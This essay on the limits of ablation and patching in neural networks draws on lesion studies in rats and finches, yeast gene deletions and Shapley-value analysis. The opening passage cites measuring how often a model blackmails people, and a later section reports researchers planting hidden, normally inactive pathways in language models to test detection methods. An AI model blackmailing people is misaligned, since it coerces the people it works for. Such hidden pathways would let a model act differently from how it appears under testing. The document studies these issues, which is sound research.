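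A researcher who zeroed Mistral's super weight and measured only how often the model blackmails people would probably see the rate fall to zero. The model does need that weight to blackmail anyone, but it also needs the weight to function at all, so the result would not show that the weight contributes anything to blackmail in particular.

Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed the largest weights in five other models, found no effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they chose those weights by size. For the five models in the table, they used the published positions, which Yu and colleagues had found by looking for the huge activations. Apple had already reported that removing thousands of other outlying weights from Llama-7B, including some larger than the super weight, does little harm. The other five models may well have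 super weights that a search by size would miss.

### Silencing a brain area that a skill does not need

A healthy part can also stop working because it suddenly loses an input it has always had, even if that input contains none of the information the part needs. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this in rats and songbirds.

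The rats had learned to earn water by pressing a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, and each had settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers injected five of them with muscimol, which temporarily silences neurons, in the part of motor cortex that controls the paw they mainly used. The drug severely disrupted the rats' timing and movements, even in the rat that received the weakest dose. Two rats that later received more of the drug made only a few single presses, which earned no water.

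The same laboratory had earlier destroyed a much larger area of motor cortex in trained rats, and these animals performed as well as before when they returned to the lever five to ten days later. This is evidence against concluding that motor cortex produces the movements. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discrepancy between the two results came to light by chance. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely to see what would happen. The rat that had received the weakest dose of muscimol later had its motor cortex destroyed too, and its skill was intact ten days afterwards.

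The researchers also used light to stimulate motor cortex in five rats. This caused no visible movement at rest, but it disrupted the skill when triggered at the first press. Suddenly activating motor cortex therefore did the same kind of harm as suddenly silencing it.

Researchers know much more about the circuit behind zebra finches' song, so they could look more closely there. A small brain area called Nif excites another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When these birds next sang, two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC.

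To test whether the drug had degraded the song by leaking into HVC, the researchers injected the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change. A third of that dose in Nif itself still degraded the song.

They then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side in freely moving birds. The operation removed more than 80 percent of Nif in only four of 11 birds, and the main results come from those four. HVC's background activity dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Its activity during song and some of the songs themselves were also badly disturbed at first. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal, and by the third day HVC's activity pattern during song differed from the original by no more than ordinary drift in the recordings. The more of Nif the operation destroyed, the greater the initial disturbance in HVC, which suggests that the disturbance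 came from the loss of Nif and not from the electric current used in the operation.

Relearning does not explain these recoveries well. The rats could not practice the task between the operation and the test, yet each returned to its own old movements. The birds with damage on both sides sang their old songs on the first day they resumed singing. Otchy and colleagues think HVC's neurons adjusted their excitability to make up for the missing input. In their computer model of HVC, removing the input from Nif often made a chain of neurons stall partway through a song. The chain completed the song again once each neuron had lowered its firing threshold. They accept that other mechanisms could give the same result.

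The researchers call Nif's role in adult song permissive because HVC needs Nif's input to stay active enough, but that input doesn't supply the song. An instructive area would supply information or computation that the rest of the circuit lacks. Motor cortex and Nif may still have instructive roles during learning, since rats need motor cortex to acquire the lever skill and Nif carries sounds that young birds need to copy a song. Silencing either area in an adult would lead a researcher to infer the wrong function, and lesioning it might suggest that it had no function.

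Many neuroscientists prefer temporary silencing to lesions because recovery after a lesion can mean that another area has taken over the lost function. Otchy and colleagues show that this preference has a drawback. HVC did change after the Nif lesion, but it regained its own function rather than taking over Nif's.

A network with fixed weights can't readjust, so every ordinary ablation is like the muscimol injection rather than the lesion a week later. Replacing M's output with its mean instead of zero helps, because later layers keep their usual level of input. Researchers could also imitate the recovery by briefly retraining the robot without M, on deliveries only. If docking returned without practice, M was probably permissive.

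### Hidden pathways

Changing M's output can also activate a hidden pathway, a route through parts that are normally inactive. Suppose that zeroing M activates a later neuron that never fires in ordinary use, and that this neuron turns the robot away from the beacon. Docking fails, as the researchers predicted, but M may have had nothing to do with docking. Most research on hidden pathways concerns patching and steering, where the intervention produces the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

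*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed how patching along a direction can open such a route, by combining a neuron that has no effect on later parts of the network with one that is normally constant. It also gave an example in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John at the store, where the model has to name the person who receives the gift. The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP block that, when patched, makes the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Patching this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, but patching the whole block slightly increased that preference. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later parts of the network, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. A direction they found in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, falling only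 from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. An effect above 100 percent means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test can also reject a genuine route. They used Makelov et al.'s toy network, which copies its input to its output through three hidden units. The first unit holds the input but doesn't affect the output, the second is always 0, and the third holds the input and passes it on. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives 5. Removing the part of that unit's direction that can't affect the output before patching gives only 1.8, so the genuine route seems to fail the test as an illusion.

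The figure of 1.8 comes from patching with a shortened direction, because removing the unreadable share also reduces the direction's length. If we restore the length to 1, as the original test does, the patch gives 5 and the genuine route passes. But the illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to distinguish the two, and the result supports neither side.

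Wu and colleagues' other objections are better. In GPT-2, patching the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. The original paper's defence is that GPT-2 spreads this signal over several parts, so one part that reliably shifts half of the preference still matters. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", since the direction does have the measured effect and its geometry is a fact about the network. This objection to the word is fair if a researcher claims only that the direction can control the answer, but it doesn't support a claim that GPT-2 normally uses the direction, because the result for the whole block suggests that it doesn't.

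Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) focus on the same distinction in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an activation divergent if the network would not produce it on natural inputs, and find that several popular interventions often create such activations. Patching can do this by combining natural values that never occur together. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$, combining the largest value on each axis gives a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle.

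Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, for example because they respond only to whether a value is positive. It is pernicious if it opens a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues construct a case with two classes of input, A and B, each with two examples:

- A: $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$
- B: $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$

One later unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four examples, so it plays no part in the network's normal decisions. Suppose a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first B example. The unit outputs 0.5 for the result, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The network's answer changes to A, but only because of a unit it never uses to recognise A. With the second B example, the same addition changes the answer through one of the units the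 network normally uses, so a researcher who looked only at the answers couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Such an intervention may also look safe in every test and then misfire in a new context. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally never triggers a third answer, C, at values below 1. After the intervention, it triggers C once it exceeds 0.75.

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for methods that learn which direction to patch. During training, they penalize the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation that should represent the same thing. In a small artificial task, this reduced divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy and helped the learned directions work on new classes. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a light penalty also reduced divergence while preserving accuracy.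 However, the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues say that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) found that this last worry is serious. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell exactly which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them. One task was to choose the right verb after "The keys near the cabinet", and another was to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king or a queen.

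They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because successes through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. This may be because a small change to the activations was enough to trigger a planted pathway. Keeping patched activations close to natural ones therefore does not guarantee that an intervention works for the right reason.

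Liu and Chen record the range of activation of each neuron downstream of the intervention in natural runs that end in the same answer. Then they repeat the intervention while holding those neurons within their ranges, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. If most of it does, the answer depended on activity that the model doesn't normally use to reach it.

The method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. This was the easier test, because holding neurons in range comes close to switching such a pathway off. The harder test used pathways that kept each neuron in range and made only their combination unusual. On the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A version of the method that also corrects unusual combinations did better in most cases, but scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

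Searching for a direction by gradient descent makes a patch more likely to work through hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100 percent of successful patches along directions found this way worked mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of such patches from nearly all to under 5 percent. But when the researchers barred the search from the genuine direction, nearly all the patches that still succeeded used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

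In the original models, with no planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is encouraging, but the same check detected at most 2.6 percent of successes through planted pathways that stayed in range, so it could have missed almost any number of such successes in the original models. One suspicious result came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of the search's 154 successes on the verb task depended on out-of-range neurons when the search could not use the most obvious directions. Liu and Chen treat these only as candidates because the model's true mechanism is unknown. Their method also examines only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it can't detect pathways through attention.

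### Controls and what they rule out

A dose-response curve helps to separate a real effect from general damage. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The intended trait usually grew stronger at low doses, peaked and then faded, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell steadily. Incoherence can't explain a change in B that appears while the text is still coherent, but it probably explains one that appears only as the text disintegrates. Researchers need to watch more than coherence, since the largest dose against task badness left Qwen able to code but unable to recognise a failed test. For an ablation, they can get a similar curve by moving M's output towards its mean in steps.

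A low dose does not rule out downstream disturbance. In the finches, a third of the usual dose affected the song in much the same way, because the injection was in the right place and disrupted the song through its effect on HVC, a downstream area.

Matched random interventions rule out that any change of the same size would have had the same effect. The injection above Nif and Apple's removal of thousands of other outlying weights were both controls of this kind. But random neurons mostly don't feed the same later parts as M, so removing them can't show whether those parts fail merely because they have lost an input. A better comparison is to remove another input that normally supplies those parts with a similar amount of activity.

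General capability tests, if chosen well, are the best way to avoid mistaking a part the whole model needs for one that serves only the function being studied. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B multiplied its perplexity by more than 4,000 but lowered its ARC-Easy score by only 13 points, because choosing among four answers is much easier than writing text. A researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would have badly underestimated the damage.

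Perplexity can mislead in the other direction. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 percent of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights, and tested the model on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model chose the right name only 17.7 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. All 26 attention heads known to handle the task remained, but the ones that normally promote the right name now promoted the wrong one. By perplexity, though, this model was less damaged than one that had lost random heads (74.6 against 140.1). A researcher using perplexity as the only control could easily have concluded that the missing neurons stored the rule for choosing names, when removing them had reversed the effect of heads that were still intact. Tests that use the same machinery as B are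 more likely to reveal this kind of damage. For the robot, one such test is whether it can still drive to a marked spot that has no charger.

In a rescue experiment, researchers restore the missing part and see whether the behaviour returns. A geneticist can insert a working copy of the gene elsewhere in a knockout mouse's DNA. This leaves the hitchhiking genes in place, so if the mouse recovers, those genes were not enough to cause the deficit.

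*Effect of expression alteration in flanking genes on phenotypes of St8sia2-deficient mice* reports that, after many generations of breeding with a common laboratory strain called C57BL/6, many embryos without the gene *St8sia2* died early. When the researchers crossed the line with 129 mice, offspring without the gene were born in the expected numbers and developed normally. Crossing it with a third strain also helped. The deaths therefore depended on the C57BL/6 versions of neighbouring genes as well as on the missing gene. Unlike in the usual hitchhiking problem, the 129 DNA protected the mice.

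Putting M back into the robot's network exactly as it was would recreate the original file, so docking would return no matter what had caused the failure. The recovery therefore wouldn't show whether losing M's function was the cause. Recovery after a drug wears off is equally uninformative. A useful rescue restores only what the researchers believe M contributes.

Suppose the robot without M docks in 31 runs out of 100. The researchers first supply M's average output, which contains no information about the beacon. If docking rises to 90, the later layers mainly needed their usual level of input, as HVC did. If it stays near 31, they add a steering signal calculated from the beacon's position. A rise to 95 would be strong evidence that the missing information caused the failure. If docking still doesn't recover, either their account of M is wrong or the removal broke something else.

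They should also hold the later neurons within their normal ranges while M is missing. If the robot docks again without any signal from M, out-of-range activity caused at least part of the failure. They should run this check on the successful rescue as well, because a calculated steering signal could bring the robot to its charger through a hidden pathway.

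## Redundancy: why removal can show no loss

Redundancy can make an important part look useless, which is the opposite of the error that off-target damage can cause. For example, the delivery robot still docks after losing either of two groups of neurons, but rarely after losing both. Premise 1 then fails for each group, even though training may have built each one for docking. Redundancy can hide a part's importance in this way even if the surviving parts don't change their activity after the removal.

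### Deleting every gene in yeast

Yeast provides the best figures on how often a single removal has no visible effect, because geneticists have deleted nearly every one of its genes, one per strain. *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues) describes this collection, which covers 5,916 genes. In a rich medium with plenty of glucose, 18.7 percent of the genes were essential, meaning that yeast could not grow without them. About 15 percent of the surviving strains grew slowly. These figures imply that yeast can lose any one of roughly 70 percent of its genes and still grow normally in that medium.

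*Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* gives two reasons why deleting a gene may show no loss. The cell may not need the gene in rich medium, for example if the gene makes an enzyme that digests one nutrient and better nutrients are available. Or other genes may do the missing gene's job, which is redundancy. Geneticists can test which explanation is right by growing the strain in other conditions or deleting a second gene.

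Changing the growth conditions reveals many effects of deleting genes. Giaever and colleagues found 62 deletion strains that were unusually sensitive to salt and 128 that were unusually sensitive to alkali. They also found ten genes that yeast needs to grow well on the sugar galactose, which biologists had missed despite decades of studying how yeast uses it.

Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, combined 14,495 such screens and found that virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one. They counted an effect as strong if it lay more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain. If the results followed a bell curve, about 0.27 percent of harmless deletions would pass that threshold by chance in each screen, so one strong result among thousands of screens is little evidence of a real effect. The median gene passed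 it in 0.6 percent of screens, about twice the chance rate.

Whether a removal shows an effect also depends on what the researcher measures. Yeast has many near-identical copies of the genes for tRNAs, the molecules that deliver amino acids to a growing protein. *A Comprehensive tRNA Deletion Library Unravels the Genetic Architecture* reports that in rich medium, 13 percent of single deletions changed how fast the yeast grew and 27 percent changed how large the population became. Few deletions did both, so a researcher who measured only growth rate would have missed most of the effects.

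Deleting a second gene tests for redundancy more directly. Two deletions are synthetically lethal if yeast survives either one alone but not both together. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008), in *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, cite an experiment that tested some 600,000 pairs and found about 4,000 that were synthetically lethal. These were fewer than one in a hundred of the pairs tested, but they included about 1,000 different genes, or 16 percent of the genome.

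Many redundant genes are duplicates, which arise when a cell copies a stretch of its DNA twice. Giaever and colleagues found that 8.5 percent of non-essential genes have a close relative elsewhere in the yeast genome, compared with 1 percent of essential genes. The collection probably understates the role of duplicates because it lacks some that were too similar for the automated method to target individually, including three genes for the pumps that remove sodium from the cell.

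Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, checked how often duplicates cover for each other. They counted pairs in which losing both genes did more harm than the two single losses would predict:

| Pairs of genes | Share that cover for each other |
|---|---|
| Duplicates from a doubling of the whole genome | 39.5% |
| Duplicates from smaller copying events | 18.4% |
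| Random pairs | About 7% |

The random pairs provide a baseline for interpreting the 18.4 percent, as random sets of neurons do in an ablation. Most duplicates no longer compensate for each other's loss, and many deletions that show no effect have some other explanation. *Fault Tolerance in Protein Interaction Networks* cites an estimate that duplicates account for at least a quarter of the deletions that show no effect.

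Parts can also do the same job without being alike, which biologists call degeneracy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat with two engines to one with sails and oars. Removal tests can detect the sails and oars more easily because they work in different conditions. On a calm day the sails are useless, so losing the oars strands the boat. Two identical engines stop working in the same conditions, so an experimenter has to remove both to learn what either one does.

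### When either part is enough

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Under a simple counterfactual test, an effect depends on a cause only if the effect would not have happened without that cause, so the breakage depends on neither throw.

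An ordinary ablation applies the same test. Let M and N be two parts, each of which is enough to produce behaviour B:

$$B = M \lor N$$

While M and N are both present, removing either one alone leaves B in place because the other sustains it. But if researchers remove N and then M, B disappears. M therefore still counts as a cause of B on the interventionist account, provided that researchers may fix N at "off" before they vary M. Testing each part only in an otherwise intact network fails to detect M's role.

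Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. Several parts usually push the output the same way and their effects add up, so removing any one of them should cause a measurable loss. However, effects that add up inside a network can still look redundant in its behaviour. Suppose that the robot's probability of docking is

$$P(\text{dock}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

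where the score $s$ is −4 without M and N, and each part adds 8. The robot then docks 2 percent of the time with neither part, 98 percent with one and more than 99.99 percent with both. Removing M lowers the docking rate by about 2 points, which a hundred runs could easily miss, but it lowers the score from 12 to 4. Researchers should therefore measure the score as well as counting successes.

Mueller objects to missing a few parts in exchange for a quick search, because the omissions would not be random. If networks store some kinds of information in several places and other kinds in only one, single ablations will systematically miss the first kind, so their picture of the network will be skewed as well as incomplete.

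Varied inputs help distinguish parts whose functions overlap only some of the time. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a model predict the names of countries. They could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a wider set would show how they differ. Mueller also recommends switching a part on where it is normally off. As with the robot's two beacon detectors, this can show that either part is sufficient even when neither is necessary.

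The most direct remedy is to remove several parts at once, but there are soon too many combinations to test. The smallest model that Li and Subramani examined has 234 heads and blocks, and researchers could test all 27,261 pairs of them. Its neurons make at least 26 billion pairs. Testing pairs may also miss redundancy among three or more parts. In a simulation of yeast metabolism, Deutscher and colleagues found that as they deleted more genes at once, lethal combinations became a smaller share of the total but more numerous. They estimated that there were about 200,000 lethal groups of four, counting only groups in which no smaller set was already lethal.

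### Dividing the credit

A list of 200,000 lethal groups doesn't say how much any one gene contributes. One way to summarise such results comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the people who produced them. Applied to a network, the rule starts with every part removed, puts the parts back one at a time in some order, and records how much performance rises when M returns. M's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

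$$\gamma_M = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_M(R)\cup\{M\}\big)-v\big(S_M(R)\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is one of the $n!$ orders in which they can return, $S_M(R)$ is the set of parts that return before M in that order, and $v$ is the network's performance with only the given parts present.

Suppose performance is 0 with neither M nor N, and 100 with either or both. M adds 100 if it is restored before N and 0 if it is restored after N. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, which is 50, and N's is the same. Removing either part alone from the intact network does not reduce performance, so single removals miss both contributions, while the Shapley value is positive for both parts.

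But 50 is also the answer for two very different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Neither | One part | Both | Cost of removing M | Shapley value of M | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | −100 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | +100 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last column shows the interaction, which is what the two parts contribute jointly minus what each contributes when the other is absent. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates that the parts depend on each other. The Shapley value alone doesn't distinguish a spare part from an indispensable one, so researchers also need either the interaction or the performance lost when only one part is removed.

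The value also shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. If any one of $k$ parts is enough, only the first one restored adds anything, and each part's value is $100/k$. Deutscher and colleagues find this reasonable, since a gene with a backup matters less to the organism, which will rarely lose both. That is a good argument about how vulnerable the cell is, but the value is a poor guide to what a gene does, because copying a gene would halve its value without changing its biochemical activity.

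In their simulation of 619 genes, single deletions revealed 131 genes that contribute to growth, while multiple deletions revealed 215. The genes that single deletions missed had little effect on overall growth, and essential genes accounted for about 95 percent of the total value. Single deletions did much worse on narrower tasks, such as making a particular amino acid. For some of these tasks, they revealed only 20 percent of the contributing genes, which together had 40 percent of the value. The same contrast could easily arise in a language model if researchers measured its overall loss instead of one behaviour.

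An exact calculation requires measuring performance for all $2^n$ combinations of parts, or about $3 \times 10^{70}$ for 234 heads and blocks. Researchers usually estimate the average from a random sample of orders, which is unbiased but has some error. Other shortcuts introduce bias. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) removes only neighbouring layers, and at most four at a time. For a model with 32 layers, its formula gives 120 tests instead of more than four billion. The method overestimates the values because it leaves out many cases where a layer adds almost nothing. It also never removes two redundant layers together if they are far apart in the model.

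Even an exact Shapley value for M comes mostly from damaged versions of the network that nobody uses. On average over all orders, half of the other parts are missing when M is restored. A language model without half of its heads and blocks writes nonsense, so many of the differences averaged into M's value may reflect how M behaves in a broken network, which brings back the worries about premise 3. The value also has no bearing on premise 4, because an accidental copy of the network would have exactly the same Shapley values.

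### Two tests on small networks

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by repeatedly altering the wiring and weights of many networks and keeping the best players. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Fakhar and Hilgetag removed each neuron and each connection individually, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 combinations of removals.

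Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score, but cutting only one of them, the neuron's connection to itself, hurt the score more than cutting any other single connection in the network.

Neuron 0 makes the agent do nothing. The input neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. When the loop is cut, neuron 0 overwhelms the other outputs and the agent stands still while the aliens shoot at it. Removing the whole neuron also removes the connection through which the input excites it, so the agent keeps playing. Cutting both the loop and that input connection is harmless for the same reason. Neuroscientists call this pattern, in which a second lesion reverses the deficit caused by the first, the Sprague effect. It was first described in cats.

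A simplified version of this case shows how the Shapley value handles it. The agent scores 100 if it plays normally and 0 if it freezes, and the only connections considered are the loop and the input connection. Both start out removed and are restored one at a time. If the loop is restored first, neither connection changes the score. If the input connection is restored first, the score falls by 100, and restoring the loop then raises it by 100. Averaged over the two orders, the loop's value is 50 and the input connection's is −50. In the real network, too, the loop had a large positive value and the input connection a large negative one. The input connection's harmful effect had not shown up in single removals, because cutting it alone made almost no difference.

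The Shapley values also ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons, whereas single removals had rated it near zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the low rating as a failure of single removals. The rating correctly reflects that the otherwise intact network plays about as well without neuron 0, but it does not show that nothing inside the neuron matters.

The single removals that hurt the score most also tended to cause the largest changes in the correlations between neurons' activities. But the size of these changes was unrelated to the Shapley values, so the agreement between the two measures made the single removals look more trustworthy than they were.

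The loop and the input connection interfere with each other, so they are not strictly redundant, though Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few strongly redundant pairs of connections. The loop may also have a selected function. Evolution could have deleted the troublesome input connection, but it added a loop to cancel it instead. If selection kept the loop for that reason, the loop's function is to correct a fault elsewhere in the network, and a network without that fault would not need it.

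In the earlier paper *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin wired a ten-neuron network by hand, so they already knew how it worked, and included some redundancy. Removing one neuron at a time failed to reveal the importance of neurons 4, 5 and 6, which were involved in the redundant connections. Recording activity, by contrast, gave a high rating to neuron 9, which has no real effect on performance.

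Their alternative was to find one contribution $c_i$ for each neuron and a single curve $f$ that together predict the effect of any combination of removals:

$$\text{performance} \approx f\Big(\sum_i m_i c_i\Big)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is intact and 0 if it is missing, and $f$ never falls as the sum rises. The curve $f$ allows for redundancy because if M and N each contribute 0.5 and $f$ already reaches its maximum at 0.5, either neuron alone is enough to reach that maximum. The team fitted the contributions and the curve to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of intact and missing neurons. The predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the network's actual performance.

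They then applied the method to three agents that had evolved to forage and navigate. Each agent had a "command neuron" that switched it between kinds of behaviour, and this neuron's value was high in all three. The motor neurons had values near zero in the agent that could sense its own position, and higher values in the two that relied on feedback from those neurons as a form of memory. These findings agreed with what the team had learned by other means. In each agent, predictions for 100 test combinations correlated with the results at 0.99 or better.

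*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003), a follow-up on evolved agents, found that contributions calculated from single removals predicted the effects of multiple removals significantly less well. This is a more convincing criticism than a difference in rankings, because two methods can rank neurons differently if they define importance differently, while a prediction about an untested removal can be checked against the result.

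Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values in a much larger network, the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of its 32 layers has eight blocks called "experts", and the model uses only some of them for any given word. The intact model scored about 65 percent on a set of school maths problems. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 percent, and removing the single most important expert lowered it by about as much.

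Dixit and colleagues suggest that many experts are redundant, but the result is weak evidence for this because the 70 experts may have little to do with arithmetic. To show redundancy, researchers would have to find experts for which removing them together lowers accuracy far more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The model's first layer is a promising place to look. Removing one expert there lowered average accuracy on simpler tasks by 16 percent, while removing the other seven together made no significant difference. Removing all eight would show how much the other seven compensate when the important expert is removed.

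### Can a part be selected as a backup?

Suppose removing both M and N makes the robot fail at docking but not at deliveries, and removing pairs of random groups of the same size has no such effect. The researchers then have good evidence that either M or N alone can bring the robot to its charger. They still don't know whether training kept N because it serves as a backup for M.

Training can't easily select for a backup, because a backup helps only when the original fails. If N is the backup for M, losing both lowers the score by 100 points, and M fails in a fraction $q$ of training runs, then N adds $100q$ points on average. If M never fails, N adds nothing, so neither the training loss nor the reward favours keeping it.

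N could have formed in other ways. Both groups may have developed early in training, when neither was reliable and each made docking more likely. Docking would then be the trained function of both, and the ability of each to compensate for the other's loss would be a by-product. Or training may have built N to reach pick-up counters, and N happens to work on chargers too.

Biologists have the same problem with duplicate genes. Mutations rarely disable the original, so a spare copy gives a cell almost no advantage, and further mutations should gradually erode what the two copies have in common. Li and colleagues found signs of this in pairs from smaller duplications. They estimated each pair's age from mutations that don't alter the protein. Among the ten youngest pairs in which one copy could still compensate for losing the other, compensation was weaker in older pairs (a correlation of 0.85).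 Most pairs of all ages no longer compensated at all.

But 32 very old pairs still did, about one in six of the old pairs in the study. Li and colleagues conclude that selection has preserved the overlap in these pairs. This is plausible, since the overlap should have eroded by now if only chance were at work, but it does not show that selection preserved the overlap as a backup. The preserved pairs tend to belong to the same groups of proteins and to interact with the same partners. Each gene may need the shared features for its own work, in which case the backup would be a side effect. Better evidence of selection for backup would be that backup genes last longer in lineages where the original gene fails more often.

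Network researchers can run the equivalent experiment, because they can control how often parts fail. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, which makes $q$ greater than zero. The researchers could train ten robots with dropout and ten without, then look for a second docking mechanism in each. If it appeared mainly in the robots trained with dropout, that would suggest that failures during training favour it. They would also have to remove the mechanism and test everything else the robot does, to check that it has no other function.

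Another test would be to damage N's weights slightly in a trained network and resume training. If training repaired N only with dropout on, then training very probably maintains N because N covers for failures.

Penalties on large weights should make useless spares rarer. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks, each with 200 hidden neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. When they removed the 40 most important neurons, accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a weight penalty, but only to 50 percent in those trained without one. The penalty had made the networks rely on fewer neurons. A spare that survives long training under such a penalty is therefore a better candidate for a selected part than one in a network trained without it.

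Failures can also come from outside the network. Suppose the charger's beacon was broken in 5 percent of the robot's training runs, and N guides the robot to the charger using a memory of the corridor layout. Removing N would show no loss while the beacon was working, but with the beacon switched off, the robot could no longer find the charger. N would then have its own trained function, docking without a beacon, which researchers could discover without removing M.

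## Compensation: when other parts take over after removal

Compensation occurs when removing one part changes the remaining parts in a way that restores some of the lost behaviour. Suppose a robot can still dock with its charger after mechanism M is removed, because mechanism N steers it there. N is redundant if it was always active alongside M and its activity stays the same after the removal. If N becomes active only when M is gone, it is compensating. Recordings from the intact robot would show a redundant N steering towards the charger, but could easily miss a compensating one.

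A part that could do the removed part's job may not compensate for its loss. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes two closely related muscle genes, *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Zebrafish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease. Extra *smyd1a* rescues them, but they don't produce more of it on their own when *smyd1b* is lost.

In worms, by contrast, disabling one gene can turn on another that was not already a working spare in the same tissue. According to *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans*, the genes *act-5* and *act-3* work mainly in different tissues. When a mutation disables *act-5*, the switch that controls *act-3* turns on in the intestine, where *act-5* normally works, and the worms show no obvious defect.

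### A deletion that did less harm than a knockdown

In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) reported that knocking out the gene *egfl7* harmed zebrafish less than knocking it down, even though a knockdown only reduces a gene's activity. The gene is active in the lining of blood vessels. According to *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, fish with a disabling mutation had no obvious defects, while fish that received a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that blocks a gene's RNA message, had severely malformed vessels.

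The morpholino might have damaged something else. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) lists such off-target effects among the usual explanations for this kind of mismatch. If the damage was off-target, the vessels don't need *egfl7*, as the healthy mutants suggest. Alternatively, the mutants may compensate for the missing gene while the knockdown fish don't. Supporting this, the emilins, a related gene family, were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish.

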